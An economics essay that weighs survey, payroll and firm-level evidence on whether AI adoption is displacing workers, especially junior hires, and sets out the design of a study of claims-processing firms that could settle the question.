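The share of American employers using AI in any business function rose from 17 per cent in November 2025 to 24 per cent in October 2026, according to Census Bureau survey data reported in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026). The survey counts a firm as a user whether it drafts a few emails with AI or runs its whole claims department on it, so the figure doesn't measure how far AI has replaced workers.

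Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms for *Will AI Replace Juniors?* The managers expected to hire fewer experienced workers as well as fewer juniors because of AI. In an experiment, the researchers asked some managers about standardised tasks and others about tasks that required judgement. The second group was 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior. These answers are only intentions, and Alchian's argument gives reason to discount them.

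Economic selection works through earnings, and the evidence that AI affects them is weaker. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

Firms can face competitive pressure to adopt AI even if adopting it doesn't raise their profits. Suppose most claims-processing firms use AI to cut their cost from $50 to $42 a claim, and competition lowers the price by the same $8. Those firms earn the same on each claim as before, but a firm that still spends $50 earns $8 less. To detect this pressure, researchers would have to look at the firms that didn't adopt AI.

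Profits may also be flat because extra work doesn't always become extra products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined the records of more than 100,000 software developers with data on their use of AI. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, or saved changes to a program, by 40 per cent. The cumulative increase was 140 per cent with interactive coding agents and 180 per cent with autonomous ones. Yet releases of finished software rose only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* App stores had moderately more new apps, but total app use didn't rise.

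Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two carry equal weight, a standard formula with that elasticity gives

output = (½ × AI effort⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

where both kinds of effort start at 1. Raising AI effort to 2.8, an increase of 180 per cent, raises output by about 24 per cent. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26 per cent unless people did more too. The equal weights are only an illustration, but they show why a company could produce far more code and have little more to sell.

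### What AI developers report about themselves

AI companies may have gone furthest in automating their own work, but the figures come from the companies themselves. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to its shared codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of this work Claude led.

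OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. OpenAI sells the systems it is describing and benefits if customers and investors think they are capable.

Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show how many people lost work. If AI writes 80 per cent of a company's code and the company produces five times as much code as before, people still write as much as they used to. Rapid growth at these companies doesn't show that automating their own work helped them beat rivals either, because they also sell a product many other firms want.

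### Whether firms that replace people do better

Competition will remove people only if firms that replace them grow faster, survive longer or take customers from firms that don't. None of these studies shows this happening.

The ADP data are poorly suited to showing whether staffed firms are losing their customers and closing, because the main sample includes only firms that were present throughout. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results hold up when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but that check tests the gap for young workers and doesn't identify which firms failed.

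Comparisons between firms that use AI and firms that don't are more relevant to the question. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) describes research by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum in which firms that adopted AI cut their early-career hiring by 22 per cent. This is evidence that adopters need fewer juniors, but not that they win business as a result. Esposito and Zhang cite the data company Revelio Labs, which found that adopters were adding staff faster than other firms, so the growth it found was not among firms that were shrinking their workforces. Growth could also have led to adoption, since a growing firm can more easily afford new software.

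Esposito and Zhang describe a study by Marchesi and Tang, who estimate that ChatGPT raised the number of new firms by more than 10 per cent in industries where AI can help most with starting a firm. These new firms were also more likely to survive and grow. They may be taking business from older firms with more staff, but the study can't show this because it compares industries.

Esposito and Zhang, who both work at the company micro1, looked for a wider shift in American employment data up to early 2026. Across 72 industries, they found that workplaces already open before ChatGPT's release lost slightly more jobs where exposure to AI was higher. The difference was 1.1 percentage points with a standard error of 1.9, so it could easily be zero.

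It may be too early to see much of AI's effect on jobs and firms. When computers spread, firms founded in 1978 or later took until 1998 to reach 42 per cent of American payroll jobs. Older firms lost about 5.7 million jobs over those twenty years, while the newer ones gained about 43 million. New firms can therefore displace old ones on a large scale without pushing people out of work, but only if the new firms also need people, and autonomous firms would not.

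### A study that could settle it

A useful study would follow every firm in a narrow industry, such as claims processing, including the ones that close. For each firm, it would record revenue, profit and how many minutes of human work go into each claim. Researchers could then separate two reasons why human work declines.

Suppose a staffed firm uses 50 minutes of human work per claim, an autonomous firm uses 10, and each handles half of all claims. Some years later the staffed firm uses 40 minutes and handles only 40 per cent of claims. The industry average has fallen from 30 minutes to 22. A standard way to divide the change is

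change = sum of (average share × change in minutes) + sum of (average minutes × change in share)

The first sum, −4.5 minutes, comes from the staffed firm cutting its own human work. The second, −3.5 minutes, comes from customers moving to the autonomous firm. Only the second directly measures selection between firms. But the staffed firm may have cut human work to avoid losing even more customers, so researchers would also need to know what happened to firms that refused to cut.

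To find out whether automation caused a firm's success, researchers would need firms to adopt it for reasons unrelated to how well they are run. For example, a software supplier with more applicants than it could serve might choose among them by lottery. Some winners could let the software decide claims alone, and others could agree to have a person approve every claim. If the first group gained customers from the second, human approval would be the disadvantage.

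Closures would be hard to study this way. If 10 per cent of firms closed in one group and 12 per cent in the other, the study would need about 3,800 firms in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Comparing market shares would probably give an answer sooner. The first step is better records. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* describes detailed data on AI use at work as a priority for separating AI's effects from those of remote work.

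### Jobs now and welfare later

Even perfect employment data would cover only one of the three losses. People can work fewer hours because nobody will hire them or because they are rich enough to take more time off. In one version of Esposito and Zhang's model, people want considerably more leisure as they get richer, and paid hours are still 0.57 per cent below their original path after 15 years, although consumption has risen.

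But the model assumes that a typical household owns all the firms and the suppliers of computing power, so people's claims on output can't disappear. It therefore can't show what would happen to someone who lived on her wage and owned nothing.

Steady employment is also weak evidence that things will go well. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that a gradual effect of AI would look the same as no effect in the payroll data so far. Job figures could look much like those of 2026 in the early years of Critch's production web scenario, or of some of Korinek and Suh's wage-collapse scenarios.

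The decline in junior hiring may matter more for influence than for income. Rost and Stephany, like Catalini and colleagues, ask where firms will find experienced workers if they stop training beginners. A 23-year-old who never becomes a claims handler may find another job at the same pay, so unemployment figures would not show that loss.
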